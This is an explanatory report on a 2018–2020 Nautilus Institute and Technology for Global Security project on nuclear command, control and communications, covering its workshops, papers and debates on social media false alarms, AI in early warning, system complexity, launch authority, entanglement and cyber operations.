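# The Nautilus Institute and Technology for Global Security project on nuclear command, control and communications: aims, workshops and papers, 2018–2020

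## What the project was and how it began in 2018

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) means the people, procedures, sensors and links through which a state decides on, orders or prevents the use of its nuclear weapons. Between October 2018 and October 2019, the Nautilus Institute and Technology for Global Security (Tech4GS), two non-profits in the San Francisco Bay Area, ran a project on these systems with partners at Stanford University and money from the MacArthur Foundation. They wanted to know how NC3 affects the risk of nuclear war, and how that risk changes when artificial intelligence, cyber operations, quantum technology and social media interact with NC3 equipment, some of which dates from the 1970s. The project consisted of three workshops, the reports on them and a series of specialist papers.

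### From a warning to an order

The American system is the most elaborate, and it is the easiest to follow because it is the best studied. When a missile leaves its silo on the other side of the world, infrared detectors on satellites pick up the launch. Long-range radars then search for the same missile, because two physically different kinds of sensor are unlikely to produce the same error at once. Staff at a warning centre compare the readings with intelligence about the adversary and judge whether an attack is under way. If they think it may be, they alert the national military command, which briefs the president. The president then decides how to respond, and any order travels over communication links to the weapons crews, who check that it is authentic before acting on it.

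Technology for Global Security's *Social Media Storms and Nuclear Early Warning Systems* (2019), the report of the project's first workshop, gives rough times for these steps. The president's decision would come at least 13 minutes after liftoff, and more probably 15. Ordering and launching a response would take at least another four to eight. A long-range land-based missile takes up to 30 minutes to arrive, so on these figures the American response would launch seven to 13 minutes before impact. A missile from a submarine offshore can land in 10 to 15 minutes, perhaps before the president has made a decision.

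Launch under attack means firing after an attack is detected but before it lands. It saves weapons that the attack would otherwise destroy, but risks responding to a false alarm. Minor false alarms are routine. The American system produced 1,152 moderately serious ones from 1977 to 1984, nearly three a week. The organisers had no current figure but thought it had probably risen.

An NC3 system must ensure that nuclear weapons work when the proper authority orders their use (positive control) and that nobody can use them otherwise, whether by accident, theft or mutiny (negative control). These aims conflict. A lock that opens only with a code from the capital strengthens negative control, but if an attack destroys the capital, the weapons behind the lock are useless. Giving field commanders the codes in advance solves that problem but makes unauthorized use easier.

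The project's other basic term is strategic stability, a condition in which no nuclear-armed state has a strong incentive to strike first or to escalate in a crisis. *Assessing the Strategic Effects of Artificial Intelligence* (Gasser, Loss and Reddie, 2018) describes the Cold War version as a condition in which neither side felt pressure to strike pre-emptively or expected the other to gain a first-strike advantage by modernising its forces. The term has since come to cover almost any kind of good relations between powers. *Annotated Bibliography for Workshop* (Loss, 2018) summarises the nuclear policy scholar James Acton's argument for a narrow definition. Acton argues that nuclear strategy involves trade-offs between stability and cost, alliances and domestic politics, and that a definition that includes all of these obscures the trade-offs.

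Hayes, Kampmark and colleagues (2019) point out in *Synthesis Report–NC3 Systems and Strategic Stability* that NC3 can either strengthen or weaken stability. If an adversary believes that orders will reach the surviving weapons even after a devastating attack, it has little to gain from attacking. But command posts and communication links are tempting targets, since destroying them might prevent retaliation without having to find and destroy every weapon. A government that doubts its links will survive has a reason to fire while the links still work. During the Cold War, both superpowers spent tens of billions of dollars hardening their systems against attack, and both had false alarms that could have led to war.

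### The organisers

Peter Hayes directed the Nautilus Institute, which publishes research on peace and security. Philip Reiner co-founded and ran Tech4GS. He had previously worked in the Obama White House, in the Pentagon's policy office and at the defence contractor Raytheon, according to the World Economic Forum's profile *Philip Reiner*. Stanford's Preventive Defense Project was the third convener. MacArthur funded the first workshop through its "X-grant" programme and also funded the second. Tech4GS relaunched as the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) on 30 July 2020, according to its announcement *We Are Shedding Our Startup Skin* (2020), so it appears under both names in the project's papers.

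Tech4GS came to nuclear weapons through its work on AI. It began holding events on AI and security in 2017, and in June 2018 it convened a roundtable with a research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and International Security*, the discussants agreed that the technology was not "ready for primetime". At a larger workshop with Livermore on 20 and 21 September, some participants held that an AI arms race had already begun. Others thought the whole subject exaggerated, because the neural networks of 2018 made odd mistakes and depended on unreliable data, and operators could not trace how the networks reached their conclusions.

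Gasser and colleagues report that participants in that workshop also saw a danger in AI that was not connected to nuclear weapons. A state might use AI to analyse surveillance data well enough to find an adversary's nuclear forces, destroy them with conventional missiles, and rely on improved missile defences to stop retaliation by any that survived. The threatened state would then have good reason to put its forces on hair-trigger alert. Participants thought the ability to carry out such a strike was still some way off, but a state that merely believed its adversary had it would have the same reason to go on alert.

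They considered it highly unlikely that any leader, democratic or autocratic, would knowingly hand launch authority to a machine. That seems right, but a leader who keeps all the authority can still decide wrongly because the information is bad, and the NC3 project started from that problem.

### What Hayes wanted to find out

Hayes gave the fullest statement of the project's aims on 22 January 2019, when he opened the second workshop. He began with the lack of up-to-date descriptions of nuclear command, control and communications systems. Scholars had studied the American system closely but had hardly studied most of the others, and he wanted a current profile of each system.

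The number of nuclear command, control and communications systems depends on what counts as one. Nine states have nuclear weapons. Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey have none of their own but take part in NATO's arrangements for delivering American ones, which brings the count to fourteen. South Africa built a small arsenal and later dismantled it, and including its old system makes fifteen to study. The organisers use all three numbers in their documents and don't always specify which they mean. Including the five NATO states is generous because the United States keeps control of the bombs, though a host's air bases and commanders could still help carry out an order.

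Hayes's second aim was to work out how NC3 affects relations between adversaries, and he distinguished three effects. Deterrence stops an adversary from acting by making it fear retaliation. Hayes's best example was the Cold War rush to harden command posts against electromagnetic pulse, the burst of energy from a nuclear explosion that can disable electronics. This rush affected how each superpower saw the other's forces. Compellence uses threats to make an adversary do something, and Hayes thought it harder to achieve and more dangerous than deterrence. He pointed to the nuclear threats that the United States and North Korea had exchanged over 28 years. Reassurance calms allies and adversaries, as when states use their warning satellites to verify an arms treaty. Hayes admitted that even people who took part in the events find it difficult to separate the effects of NC3 from those of the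 weapons themselves.

Lastly, he wanted to find problems common to all the systems and remedies their operators could share. His suggestions included a common vocabulary, a library of key documents, more hotlines, and a code of conduct modeled on the 2002 missile code, which 138 states had joined.

The meeting centred on how the arrival of artificial intelligence, quantum computing, cyberwarfare, autonomous vehicles and social media would affect "legacy" NC3 systems and the organisations that run them. A legacy system is old equipment or software still in service, often joined to newer parts.

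Hayes had in mind a precedent from the 1980s, when a handful of scholars, working largely from open sources, made command and control a public subject. Desmond Ball published *Can Nuclear War Be Controlled* in 1981. Paul Bracken and Bruce Blair each later turned a dissertation on the subject into a book. Ashton Carter, later US defence secretary, edited *Managing Nuclear Operations* with John Steinbruner and Charles Zraket in 1987. Hayes credited this group with a "huge impact", including wide acceptance that nobody could control a nuclear war once it had begun. He supported this with a reading list but did not link any of the books to a particular decision, so his claim is better evidence of what he hoped the project would do than of what outside scholars can achieve. He also mentioned a Russian counterpart, Vladimir Yarynich's 2003 study, which he said was almost unknown in the West.

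This time, however, the US military was asking for ideas. General John Hyten headed US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, and the defence secretary, Jim Mattis, had put him in charge of NC3. On 21 November 2018 Hyten signed a memorandum on a "Next Generation NC3 Enterprise". *The Next Generation NC3 Enterprise*, a brief that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote in reply, quotes his call for an "overhaul of our existing processes", from setting requirements to budgeting. Nelson (2018), in *Stratcom Seeks Input to Update Nuclear C3 Enterprise Architecture*, reported that companies and universities had until 15 February to send white papers of no more than six pages about a system meant to serve from 2030 to 2080. The January workshop took place about three weeks before that deadline.

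Hyten told senators in late February 2019 that the old system was fairly safe from cyberattack mainly because it was about half a century old, and that it would need replacing within a decade, according to the Exchange Monitor's *STRATCOM Seeking Aid From Industry to Protect Next NC3 System From Cyber Threats*. He wanted a successor with so many routes for a message that no attacker could block them all. Air Force Magazine's *Military to Vet NC3 Enterprise Proposals* reports that when he brought his advisers together in one room, their answer "ended up looking like it used to", but when he asked them separately, they had new ideas. Strategic Command has continued to seek outside help, and Defense Daily's *STRATCOM Wants Innovation Alliance To Advance NC3 Technologies* describes a standing alliance that the command is creating with businesses and universities.

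### The first workshop: social media and early warning

The project's first workshop grew out of a series of false alarms. In August 2017 people on Guam received a mistaken danger warning. In September American military families in South Korea got fake orders to evacuate. In January 2018 people in Hawaii received phone alerts about an incoming ballistic missile, and within days Japan's public broadcaster sent a mistaken alert about a North Korean missile. In *Reducing the Risk That Social Media Storms Trigger Nuclear War*, Hayes (2018) was concerned less with the frightened public than with how a nuclear adversary might interpret the commotion. He ranked the fake evacuation order as the most dangerous of the four because North Korean analysts would probably take the departure of American civilians as a sign of a coming attack.

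The United States can check a rumour of an attack against its own satellites and radars almost at once, but North Korea has no long-range sensors and might first hear of an attack through Twitter or Facebook. Hayes argued that official denials might not help, because a suspicious government could wonder why so many people were suddenly insisting that no attack was under way. He proposed an independent warning system that every nuclear-armed state could consult, fed by seismic monitors, small satellites and observers in cities.

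The organisers held a meeting on the problem that October, in a conference room that the Hewlett Foundation lent them. Tech4GS's edition of the report *Social Media Storms and Nuclear Early Warning Systems* (2019) dates the meeting to 10 October, while the Nautilus Institute's web edition dates it to 20 October. The meeting followed the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not attribute it to a speaker or an affiliation.

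They considered how an online falsehood could lead to a nuclear decision. They assumed that no commander would launch on the strength of social media posts alone, but conceded that even this assumption "may not be sound". They worried that if tension was high and a warning centre already had an ambiguous reading, a flood of posts about missiles on the move could tip its assessment from "no attack" to "possible attack". The posts might come from a head of state, from bystanders filming a launcher, or from millions of people repeating a false alarm. They also saw an indirect path, in which public fury makes restraint politically too damaging for a leader at home.

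The direct path has a precedent in the Cuban Missile Crisis. A radar site mistakenly ran an exercise tape that seemed to show a missile from Cuba just as a real satellite passed overhead, and the two unrelated events appeared to confirm each other. A social media storm could likewise seem to confirm a false warning. Technology for Global Security adds that Strategic Command already streamed Twitter feeds onto its battle deck monitors, though outsiders did not know what part the feeds played in assessing threats.

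Participants had no case of social media setting off a nuclear alert to study, so they used evidence from other fields. In her work on the anti-vaccination movement, Renée DiResta described how a few large networks, ranking algorithms and precise targeting had let a technically skilled minority reach a vast audience. Brittan Heller found that 1,631 Twitter accounts, out of 313 million, had sent more than two-thirds of the anti-Semitic tweets aimed at journalists. In a September 2014 hoax, people used fake accounts to report an invented attack, supported by doctored CNN screenshots and working copies of television stations' websites. From this evidence, the organisers drew what they called an "unavoidable" conclusion that people or states may try to provoke a nuclear attack through social media, and that their audience will probably include some of the people who assess warnings and command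 weapons.

The first half of that claim is plausible, but the analogies don't give enough support for the second. Unlike people in nuclear command, parents deciding whether to vaccinate a child have no infrared satellites, training in false alarms or colleagues assigned to question their judgment. The one case close to the subject suggests the opposite, since US Forces Korea quickly countered the fake evacuation order with its own messages. Participants also heard about networks that send reliable alerts quickly, such as Hala Systems, which warns Syrian civilians of air raids through Telegram and Facebook. The Future of Life Institute's *Three Tweets to Midnight* acknowledges that there are few cases from which to draw conclusions.

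Participants then split into teams, and each team worked on a crisis set in 2021. They called the harmful effect of social media a "short circuit" and had to invent a "circuit breaker", a way to block the falsehood or supply a credible correction in time.

In the Korean scenario, South Korean marines shoot down an airliner by mistake, early reports blame the North, and a fake evacuation order spreads as both sides arm. The team proposed setting up a joint fact-finding mission, agreeing on procedures for working with the press, and sending civilians into North Korea as human shields. In the South Asian scenario, terrorists cause an explosion at an Indian nuclear site and claim to hold two Pakistani warheads, while posts by a submarine's crew suggest that Pakistan is putting nuclear weapons to sea. The team proposed that the platforms slow all traffic except messages from approved scientists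 and officials. It said this "might not work", partly because a single platform that refused could keep amplifying the panic.

In the NATO–Russia crisis, American sensors show incoming missiles and the Russian president does not answer the hotline. The team working on this scenario wanted a new international body to detect launches, check reports and send the same findings to every nuclear-armed government. The body would have no peacekeeping role, so that fewer people would have a reason to corrupt it. In the last crisis, over Taiwan, satellite data indicate that two Chinese missiles are heading for Guam and Okinawa, but none of China's millions of smartphone users has posted about a launch. The CIA cannot tell whether censors removed the posts or the satellite was wrong. China stops the escalation by silencing nationalist accounts at home, as a signal, and by sending word through businessmen,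 a former UN secretary-general and the Pope that the missiles are conventional and will fall in the sea.

A brief from the Toda Peace Institute describes these scenarios as "hypothetical, imaginary". The same people wrote the crises and the ways out of them, so a circuit breaker that works in a scenario is no evidence that it would work in a real crisis. Several of the circuit breakers depend on goodwill that the crisis would already have used up. It is also unclear why a president with missiles apparently minutes away would trust a new international body over the national warning system, unless years of routine use had earned that trust.

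An exercise like this is better at showing what is missing. *Nuclear Early Warning Systems and Social Media Storms*, published by the Institute for Security and Technology, recounts a participant from a large platform remarking that if such a campaign touched nuclear weapons, "we wouldn't even know who to call". That gap existed whether or not one accepts the vaccination analogy. Every team also ended up needing people whom the leaders trusted to talk to one another directly.

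### The three workshops

| Date | Place | Subject | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2018 | Hewlett Foundation | Social media and nuclear early warning | Report of 8 January 2019 |
| 22–23 January 2019 | Hoover Institution, Stanford | NC3 systems around the world | Synthesis report of 5 May 2019 and a list of 29 papers |
| October 2019 | San Francisco Bay Area | Communication between leaders in a crisis | CATALINK, a proposed last-resort hotline |

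## The January 2019 workshop on nuclear command systems around the world

The second workshop was held on 22 and 23 January 2019 at the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford. It was closed but unclassified, and the Chatham House Rule applied again. *NC3 Systems and Strategic Stability* (Hayes, Kampmark and colleagues, 2019), the synthesis report of that May, gives the number of experts as fifty in its introduction but lists "about 30 experts plus observer participants" in an appendix. The observers, who came from unnamed agencies, may explain the difference. The group included historians, lawyers, engineers, computer scientists and serving and retired officers, most of whom would not normally attend the same meetings.

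On the first day, speakers described national systems and discussed armed groups that might want nuclear weapons. On the second, they discussed the American system and other technologies that must keep working under stress. Earthquakes had cut the fibre-optic cables of tsunami warning networks and nearly left some regional commands out of contact. Electricity grids, like NC3, depend on control software that an attacker might get into. The comparisons are limited because engineers can observe how a grid performs in real emergencies, but nobody can test a nuclear command system in the conditions of a nuclear war.

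The workshop covered ten of the fifteen systems Hayes wanted to study. Judging by the list of papers, these were the systems of the nine nuclear-armed states and Turkey. Most of the researchers were outsiders working against official secrecy, and Hayes and colleagues call their claims "necessarily modest". Participants mainly discussed command and control and said little about communications. The rapporteur and the conveners take sole responsibility for the conclusions. Because of the Chatham House Rule, a reader often can't tell whether a view was common or came from one person, or whether that person had ever worked in such a system.

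### Artificial intelligence and other new technology

Participants warned repeatedly against exaggerating what artificial intelligence could do. Machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from examples instead of following written rules, was still largely untested outside the laboratory, where it could behave unpredictably and an adversary could exploit its weaknesses. The problem is worse for a program meant to recognise a nuclear missile attack, because it has no real attacks to learn from.

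Participants also thought that better data processing, analysis and early warning could give leaders a more accurate picture and so make a mistaken launch less likely. But the same tools would give attackers new systems to deceive. Attackers might forge data that looks like a strike, or break in and mislead the software that interprets sensor readings or advises commanders. It could also become harder to tell who was responsible. Participants expected people to remain involved for the foreseeable future and to keep making mistakes. One view was that AI, quantum computing and big data would transform warfare regardless of their effect on nuclear command. Hayes and colleagues concede that these points did not clearly explain how more powerful technology creates more vulnerability.

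In Russia's early warning system, algorithms already interpreted the sensor data, and a human monitor rarely had to step in. Speakers thought the system could go wrong because of staff errors, natural phenomena that the algorithms did not account for, or poor knowledge of other countries' missiles. A monitor who rarely has to correct the system may also be badly prepared to do so when it is wrong.

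American policy has since become more explicit on this point. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) records a 2022 commitment to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's nuclear decision. In the defence authorisation act for 2025, Congress added that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the requirement that people take positive action to carry out an order. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, said the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making". Under these commitments, a person could still rely on software they have no time to check.

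Participants contrasted China with the United States, which must replace a vast array of old equipment without interrupting service. China started with a much simpler system and was building new technology into it from the bottom up, including AI and quantum communications. Participants saw evidence that China already used such technology to combine intelligence and improve remote sensing, and they worried that it might adopt new tools eagerly without clearly understanding their weaknesses. They were unsure whether Chinese military thinkers had embraced full automation or wanted an equivalent of Russia's "Dead Hand", a system for ordering retaliation after an attack has killed the leadership.

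An improvement to one state's system can also frighten another state. Quantum communications might offer what one participant called "perfect crypto". But a weaker adversary that could no longer read its opponent's messages, and feared for the security of its own, might take bigger risks to compensate. Replacing old equipment is itself a hazard, because rivals have to guess what the new system is for.

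Cyberattacks worried participants more directly. An intruder in the warning software could make it report a launch that had not happened or misjudge a real one, and an intruder elsewhere could stop weapons from working. Secrecy makes defence harder, because people who work on breaking into systems often can't share what they know with those who protect the systems. Some participants wanted designers to assume that intruders were already inside. Participants did not settle whether a state might answer a cyberattack with nuclear weapons, though American policy at the time suggested this was possible.

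### Complexity and the FAB-T terminals

Hayes and colleagues conclude that nuclear commanders cannot fully understand how their existing systems work, let alone their future ones. The AI discussion alone does not support so strong a claim, but the size of the American system makes it more believable. In 2017 an Air Force general put the number of component systems at 107. Papers at the workshop gave 109 and 160, and the Congressional Research Service now cites an estimate of 250. The counts probably use different definitions, but they do not suggest that anyone has a settled inventory. Participants also heard that outsiders might be shocked by how little ability the operators had to model the whole system and simulate its failures.

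The meeting's most frequent refrain was "Complexity is the enemy of security." Software has no natural limit on size, so designers can always add another function. Each addition creates new ways for the parts to interact, so a serious accident can happen even when every component works as intended. It also gives attackers more places to look for a flaw and makes reviewers less likely to find it first.

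In support, participants cited the British computer scientist Tony Hoare, who said in his 1980 Turing Award lecture that software can be designed to be so simple that it obviously has no faults, or so complicated that it has no obvious faults. He said the simple way was much harder, and that "the price of reliability is the pursuit of the utmost simplicity". He was talking about programming languages that committees had overloaded with features, but he ended with a warning about Ada, which the US Department of Defense was sponsoring.

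Eric Grosse, a former head of security engineering at Google, wrote *Security at Extreme Scales* (2019) for the workshop. Gmail and its related services run on about two billion lines of code, and Grosse considered them reasonably secure because large teams constantly search for flaws and repair them. There is no second chance after a successful attack on nuclear command, so he wanted its critical communication equipment to resemble a Unix computer of the late 1970s, small enough for outsiders to check in full. He thought that training a deep learning system would be too complicated for such a machine, but that it might run the finished model, which needs only fairly simple arithmetic. The program would be short, but a reviewer could read every line and still not know how the model would respond to an unfamiliar input.

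The synthesis report's main example is the Family of Advanced Beyond Line-of-Sight Terminals (FAB-T), equipment that lets the president and senior commanders send orders by satellite. The Pentagon wanted one family of terminals for command posts and bombers, in both nuclear and conventional operations. Boeing won the development contract in 2002. By 2010 the programme had produced about 1.3 million lines of code, according to the Department of Defense's *DoD DT&E and SE FY 2011 Annual Report*. In September 2011 it had 108 open reports of software anomalies, and engineers were finding new ones about as fast as they closed old ones. The software was failing 8,754 times per million hours; the target for the end of the contract was 157.

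Hayes and colleagues then discuss a later test in which nuclear emergency messages failed to arrive or arrived corrupted, but they do not mention that the terminals in that test came from a different company. DOT&E's *FAB-T*, the 2014 review by the Pentagon's operational testing office, records that the Air Force had brought in Raytheon as a competitor and chose it over Boeing in June 2014. DOT&E's *FAB-T* for 2015, which covers Raytheon's design, reports the message failures. Some occurred after a terminal switched from one satellite beam to another, and others involved messages written with an older government application. The programme manager traced the problems to faulty software. Raytheon fixed most of them, but a further flight test found new problems.

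So Boeing's 1.3 million lines of code did not cause the lost messages. The example still gives some support to the case for simplification, since two companies tried to meet much the same requirement and both had serious software trouble. However, the Department of Defense also blamed the delays on a lack of senior, experienced officials in charge, and better management might have helped without any simplification. The terminals eventually entered service. By January 2023, more than 23 years after the programme began, Raytheon had delivered 78 of the 84 command post terminals, and 47 were available for trial operations, according to the Department of Defense's *Selected Acquisition Report* (2022). The Pentagon had postponed the bomber version in 2013 because it lacked the money to fit it to the aircraft, so the plan to serve every user with one family of terminals had already failed.

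Many participants were relieved to hear the opposite case, that engineers could build "radically simpler" systems through which a president could still command nuclear forces during an attack. The United States had done well with simple, clever designs and cautious engineering. Some blamed its recent troubles on fashions such as rapid fielding and cutting layers of testing. They thought simplicity has to begin with the requirements, before anyone signs a contract, because large budgets encourage officials to ask for more.

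The synthesis report contains no design for such a system and acknowledges that each country would still have to decide which kinds of simplicity help. Grosse's proposal is more concrete but narrower. He expects sensors, and the software that combines their readings, to remain complicated, which leaves the warning side, where a false alarm would begin, largely unsolved. Simplicity also competes with Hyten's wish for so many message routes that no attacker could block them all. Several simple, independent routes might satisfy both aims, as long as no single large program connects them.

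### Who can order a launch

The national profiles showed how little the nuclear-armed states have in common. The table compares four of them, as participants described them.

| State | Who can order use | How authority reaches the weapons | What remained unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | The prime minister, who may name deputies; the armed forces have no formal part in the decision | Each missile submarine carries a letter from the prime minister, which the captain may open only after a complex series of steps | The details of those steps |
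| France | The president, who holds half of the codes; two senior military figures also take part | Orders go to the nuclear forces, including submarines | How orders reach the submarines, and whether officers would carry them out |
| China | The Central Military Commission, under Communist Party leadership | Warheads have traditionally been in storage away from missiles; liaison officers can travel to units that lose contact | Whether strict control still matters more than surviving an attack |
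| Pakistan | Civilians in name, the army in practice | Central control in peacetime, with pressure to release authority once weapons are in the field | When commanders in the field would gain the ability to fire |

Scholars often divide nuclear command systems into assertive ones, in which leaders keep control until the last moment, and delegative ones, in which commanders receive authority in advance. Participants found this division too rigid. A state may keep physical locks on its land-based missiles but give submarine crews the ability to fire, because a submarine can lose contact with the capital. It may also hold authority tightly in peacetime and loosen it in a crisis. Every nuclear-armed state plans to hand its weapons over at some point to the people who fire them, so it is more useful to ask when each state would do so. Britain has perhaps the most firmly civilian system of the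 four, but after a devastating attack that system could depend on one captain reading a letter.

Pakistan faces a sharper dilemma over whether to move its nuclear weapons forward. It relies on them to offset India's larger conventional forces, but they are vulnerable, and it lacks real-time surveillance and early warning. Moving the weapons forward makes the threat to use them more believable but exposes them to theft, accident and an Indian first strike. One participant argued that Pakistan's leaders might try to keep central control until the moment of use, but others thought this impossible on a battlefield. India's political arrangement is almost the reverse of Pakistan's, with civilians and scientists in charge and a military that has usually felt excluded.

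Leaders can also delegate authority hastily during a crisis. In August 1976, after a confrontation over trimming a poplar tree in the demilitarized zone between the two Koreas, the United States sent bombers and moved tactical nuclear forces in Korea. President Ford gave the American commander advance authority to strike North Korean barracks if anyone interfered with the tree-cutting. Hayes and colleagues argue that this effectively let a field commander restart the Korean War, possibly with nuclear weapons, and they note that lists of nuclear near misses never include the incident.

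### Sole authority, the law and shared safety technology

In the United States the president alone can order a nuclear strike. Officers who receive the order might disobey it at their own legal risk, but they have no veto. Some participants wanted a check on this power, perhaps a second signature on the French model. They pointed to past near misses and to stories of leaders behaving irrationally, although the greater worry was a leader with bad information or bad advice. Opponents replied that every extra person slows a decision when there may be only minutes to act, and that a check might leave the decision to someone even less rational.

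Hayes and colleagues find no clearly preferable arrangement, yet their summary calls for "immediate policy attention" to single-person command. The case for speed rests largely on launch under attack. Participants expected that a thorough rethink of NC3's purpose would almost certainly lower the priority of that option outside a long crisis, because they did not consider an attack out of the blue realistic. If they were right, a president would usually have time to consult, and the main argument against requiring a second person to approve a launch would be much weaker. The workshop raised this possibility but did not examine it in depth.

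The legal dispute was about how to classify command systems. The US Air Force classes NC3 as a weapon system, and states have a duty to review the legality of new weapons. Some participants therefore argued that lawyers should review command systems too, and that everyone who plans or relays a strike must take care to spare civilians. Others thought the duty to review already covered command systems, because nuclear weapons can't work without them. There was little sign that most nuclear-armed states carry out such reviews.

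The law is also unsettled on nuclear use itself. In 1996 the International Court of Justice found such use hard to reconcile with humanitarian law but could not conclude that it would be unlawful in every circumstance. Soldiers must refuse a manifestly unlawful order, but governments that regard their arsenals as legal will not accept that an authenticated launch order is manifestly unlawful. The requirement of proportionality is little practical help in choosing targets. Realist participants doubted that any of this would matter once a nuclear war had begun. American guidance from 2013 does require nuclear war plans to follow the law of armed conflict, so the law can at least influence the options that planners prepare beforehand, when there is still time for legal advice.

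Participants also disagreed about sharing safety technology with rivals. The obvious candidate was the permissive action link, a coded lock on a weapon. Supporters wanted the United States to stop treating these locks as ultra-secret and to help others prevent accidental or unauthorised use. Grosse added that this was in the United States' own interest, because leaders who don't trust their command systems have a strong incentive to delegate launch decisions, which raises the odds of an accidental or rogue launch. He therefore wanted the United States to help its adversaries build systems that even American hackers could not break into.

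The objections were mostly practical. Sharing might breach the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it might look like another way for the established powers to assert their dominance. American attempts to share locks with the Soviet Union and later with Russia had failed, and since Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 the two sides could not even discuss it. One participant cited a Russian missile that broke the treaty on intermediate-range weapons and warned that a country loses by keeping an agreement the other side breaks. China had asked the United States for help and been refused, while Pakistan had turned down an offer because accepting might reveal how its weapons worked. Cyber operations make openness harder still, because a state can display its missiles and still deter with them, but if it reveals a flaw in a rival's network, the rival can repair it.

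Pakistan's refusal suggests that offering help would not be enough, since a government has little reason to trust a lock designed by a potential enemy. Grosse proposed publishing the designs so that every side could inspect them, starting with a hotline simple enough for bitter adversaries to check.

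## The papers written for the January 2019 workshop

The synthesis report ended with a list of 29 papers that the organisers planned to publish during 2019. The Nautilus Institute and Tech4GS published each one simultaneously, beginning on 14 May with Paul Bracken's *NC3 in a Multipolar Nuclear World* (2019). Ten of the papers profile national systems. The rest deal with new technology and attacks on command systems, with how leaders reach decisions and what the law allows, or with lessons from other fields, including the American electricity industry, the subject of Mason Willrich's paper.

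At least eleven of the 29 papers appeared, nine of them under their listed titles. One of the nine is the American profile, Jeffrey Larsen's *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2019). Elsa Kania's paper on Chinese technology appeared under the title *Emerging Technologies, Emerging Challenges* (2019). Leonid Ryabikhin's paper on missile warning is on the Institute for Security and Technology's *early warning* page as *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*. Ryabikhin concludes that the lack of contact between the American and Russian militaries makes a dangerous situation worse.

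Reiner and Hayes also interviewed authors for a podcast, *The Fourth Leg*. The name adds NC3 to the nuclear "triad" of land-based missiles, submarines and bombers. The episodes follow the papers closely. In the episode *The Curse of Flexibility* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2019), for instance, the engineer Nancy Leveson makes the same case for cautious design as in her paper, published the same day.

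### Why weaker states might take risks

In *NC3 and Crisis Instability*, Daryl Press (2019) begins with what a government can do when it fears that its nuclear weapons would not survive an attack. It can build more of them, keep them on higher alert, or disperse them and let more people launch them. These steps protect the arsenal, but they can start an arms race or make an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely. In a crisis they can also look like preparations for a nuclear strike, which gives the adversary a reason to strike first.

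An attacker can put missiles at risk without paralysing the command system, because delaying a warning or an order may give other weapons enough time to destroy the missiles on the ground. Even limited damage to NC3 can therefore look like the start of a disarming strike.

Press thinks such damage is becoming more likely. Accurate missiles can now destroy hardened bunkers, and better sensors, with AI helping to sift the data, make mobile equipment harder to hide. There are also fewer targets to hit, as Press estimates that even the United States has only a few dozen critical NC3 sites, compared with hundreds of targets associated with its missiles, submarines and bombers. Almost every major American operation since 1991 has opened with strikes on radars, military communications and leaders.

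Pakistan, North Korea and Russia make the problem worse by relying on nuclear weapons to stop a stronger conventional army. A single retaliatory salvo at targets chosen in advance requires little from a command system. To use a few weapons in the middle of a war, leaders must follow the battle for days or weeks and know which of their own forces survive. They must then plan a limited strike, send the order, judge the result and still be able to negotiate. Modest damage to the command system could make this impossible, so these governments may feel pressure to act early.

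Press concludes that it would be "surprising" if a major conventional war in Korea did not go nuclear. That is stronger than the evidence supports. The American air campaigns since 1991 were against states without nuclear weapons, so nobody has seen how a nuclear-armed government reacts to one. A leader who expects to lose control might also settle early. Press concedes that his earlier modelling with Keir Lieber covered attacks on delivery systems but not NC3, so the claim that NC3 is more vulnerable rests on reasoning about numbers and budgets.

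### Entanglement

Nuclear and conventional forces often share sensors, satellites or communication links, so an attack on one affects the other. This sharing, called entanglement, makes conventional strikes more dangerous. James Acton's *For Better or for Worse* (2019) is mainly about what he calls incidental attacks, in which a state strikes shared equipment to win a conventional war and damages its adversary's nuclear command system as a side effect.

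New weapons can create this problem. A boost-glide weapon rides a rocket to high speed and then glides to its target, mostly out of sight of the ground radars that track ballistic missiles. The satellites that warn of nuclear attack are the best way to detect its launch. If the United States deploys conventional gliders, Russia's warning satellites will become useful in conventional war, which will give American commanders a reason to attack them. If they did, Russia would lose some of its nuclear warning in the middle of a war, without knowing whether the United States intended that.

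Acton's simplest remedy is to make military staffs aware of the danger, perhaps by putting one senior official in charge of it. Planners who know how an attack might look from the other side can choose different targets or design systems that survive the loss of a satellite. This is cheap and probably worth doing. It is less convincing as a way to calm the victim, because a government under attack would have to accept the more innocent explanation when it might lose its arsenal if it were wrong.

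Other remedies involve trade-offs. NATO has few troops near the Baltic states, so in a war it would probably strike deep inside Russia, including at command systems, to gain time for reinforcements to arrive. Stationing more troops in the region would reduce the need for such strikes, but Russia would find it provocative. Separating the two kinds of command system would address the cause, but workshop participants thought this unlikely and saw good military reasons for keeping them together, according to Hayes and colleagues.

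Acton also suggests agreements to count gliders under arms treaties, to stop testing anti-satellite weapons above a certain altitude, and not to use cyber operations against command systems. In 2019, he thought even starting such talks would be exceptionally hard. The prospects have since worsened. Doreen Horschig (2025), in *On The Horizon*, writes that Russia has abandoned arms control commitments and used nuclear threats to deter Western support for Ukraine.

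Acton had researched only the American rivalries with Russia and China, but he thought any two nuclear-armed states would very likely face the same risk. In *Communication Disruption Attacks on NC3* (2020), which was not one of the original 29 papers, Bracken similarly warned that attacking an enemy's communications makes uncontrolled escalation more likely.

### Cyber operations and the problem of secrecy

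In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, Jon Lindsay (2019) argues that cyber operations are a poor match for nuclear deterrence because a government may not notice an intruder in its computers, whereas it usually notices when a missile hits a radar station. A nuclear threat deters only an adversary who knows about it, but an intrusion has to stay hidden to work.

Lindsay lists 21 routes to nuclear escalation and considers one, which he calls the cyber commitment problem, the most dangerous because leaders could follow it while thinking clearly. Most of the others require confusion, misperception or an accident. The problem arises when a state secretly disables part of its rival's nuclear command system. The state then expects to suffer less in a war, so it makes tougher demands. The rival refuses them because it still believes that its deterrent works. The intruder cannot correct this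 belief without revealing the intrusion, so the two sides may find no settlement that both prefer to fighting.

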